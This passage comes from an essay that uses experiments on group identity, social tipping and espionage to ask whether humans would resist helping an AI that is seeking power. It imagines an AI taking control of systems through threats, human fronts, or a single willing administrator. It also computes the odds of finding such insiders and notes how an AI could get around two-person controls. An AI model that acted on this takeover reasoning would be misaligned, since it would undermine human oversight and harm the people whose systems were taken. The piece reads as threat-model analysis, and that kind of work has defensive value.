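*Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, by Ehret, Constantino and colleagues, gives the best evidence that an identity barrier can last. Around the 2020 US election, the researchers formed online groups of about a dozen people, either all Democrats or all Republicans. In each round, members played in random pairs and earned more if both partners picked the same one of two options. Once a group had settled on an option, the researchers changed the payoffs for about half its members,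 who would now earn most by switching to the other.

In some groups, the options were the symbols @ and #, and the switch spread far beyond the members with new payoffs. Most people had switched by the end. In other groups, each option was a picture of Biden and Trump. *Group identities make social tipping unreliable*, a plain-language account of the experiment, explains that the pictures showed the candidates in winning and losing poses. These groups settled on the picture of their own candidate winning. When the payoffs changed, some of the members who could earn more by switching did so, but few others followed. The groups kept disagreeing and lost money as a result.

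This is like the crowd that stops at ten. But when half a group has switched, a member whose payoffs haven't changed earns about the same from either option, so even a slight dislike of choosing the rival's victory could keep people from switching. The experiment doesn't show that they would have held out if nearly everyone else had switched.

A clear majority does seem to make a difference. In another experiment on abortion, Gershon and Fridman again had people choose between adding $1 to their opponents' donation and taking $1 from their own side's. Of those told nothing about other people's choices, 39% helped the opponents. This rose to 58% among those who learned that 70% of people on their own side had done so. This second group also read a comment from someone who cared too much about the cause to take money away from it, so the argument, rather than the number, may have persuaded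 some of them. Learning that 70% had refused to help the opponents made no significant difference, perhaps because people already expected that.

An identity barrier may therefore hold when a large minority has joined but weaken once a majority has. That weakening would be of little use to an AI stuck at ten supporters out of 100, but it would matter more if the AI got past the halfway point by some other means, such as threats or a human front.

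Growing support may also remove only the part of the identity barrier that comes from other people's disapproval. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, offered 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area a small reward for letting the researchers donate to an anti-immigration organisation. Some participants read that Hillary Clinton had won the county in 2016, and others read that Donald Trump had won the wider metropolitan area, both of which were true. Among people who expected others in the area to see their choice, 20% allowed the donation after reading about Clinton's win and 33% after reading about Trump's. Among those who expected anonymity, the figures were 30% and 31%.

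The news made people less embarrassed to support the organisation without making them like it more. Similarly, the first few thousand people to join an AI might encourage others who already wanted to join, but not people who would feel like traitors even if nobody found out. That feeling may be a large part of the barrier, since Gershon and Fridman found people just as reluctant to help their opponents in private as in public.

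Being watched can even weaken resistance. In the Pakistani experiment, the share of men who refused 100 rupees from the US government fell from 25% to 17% when they thought other participants would see their choice. The researchers think the men wanted to fit in with the majority, who took the money. Once most people in a town were cooperating with an AI, the rest might be embarrassed to refuse.

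It may also matter who sides with the AI first. Valentim, Dinas and Ziblatt (2025), in *How Mainstream Politicians Erode Norms*, found that anti-immigrant statements by mainstream politicians weakened norms of tolerance more than similar statements by radical-right politicians. The radical-right statements seemed to provoke a backlash among left-wing people. If AI's most eager supporters look like extremists, they may put other people off. A respected finance minister who reluctantly recommended a deal with the AI could win over many more people than a group who want AI to replace humanity.

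### A few people in the right jobs

An AI may not need many supporters. To take control of a particular computer system, it might need only one administrator, who could help secretly without waiting to see what anyone else does.

Espionage shows how much damage one person can do. John Walker, a US Navy radioman with access to secret codes, spied for the Soviet Union for about 20 years. He recruited a few helpers, but he didn't need thousands of other Americans to change sides first, nor did he need to believe that the Soviet Union would win the Cold War. The threshold formula fits secret helpers badly because they can take payment immediately and have more to fear from discovery than from the contender's defeat. Making an AI's victory look unlikely would do little to deter someone like Walker.

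Known cases like his are rare. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, identified 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. Of the 67 who began after 1989, 60% had volunteered and 68% received no payment. Money was a motive for 28% and divided loyalties for 22%. But the 209 include people who leaked secrets or broke export laws, some of whom had not joined a foreign power, and exclude any spies who were never caught.

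Even if willing helpers are rare, an AI has a good chance of finding one when many people have the access it needs. Suppose one person in 100 would help, and any of 300 employees could open a certain system. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one is willing is 95%. A stronger barrier that halved the share of willing people would reduce this chance only to 78%. If just 50 employees had access, halving the share would reduce the chance from 39% to 22%.

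Requiring two people to act together would make a much bigger difference. The chance that both members of a randomly chosen pair are willing is one in 10,000, and halving the share of willing people reduces it to one in 40,000. But the AI would try to choose the pair itself, or persuade one willing employee to recruit a friend, as Walker did.
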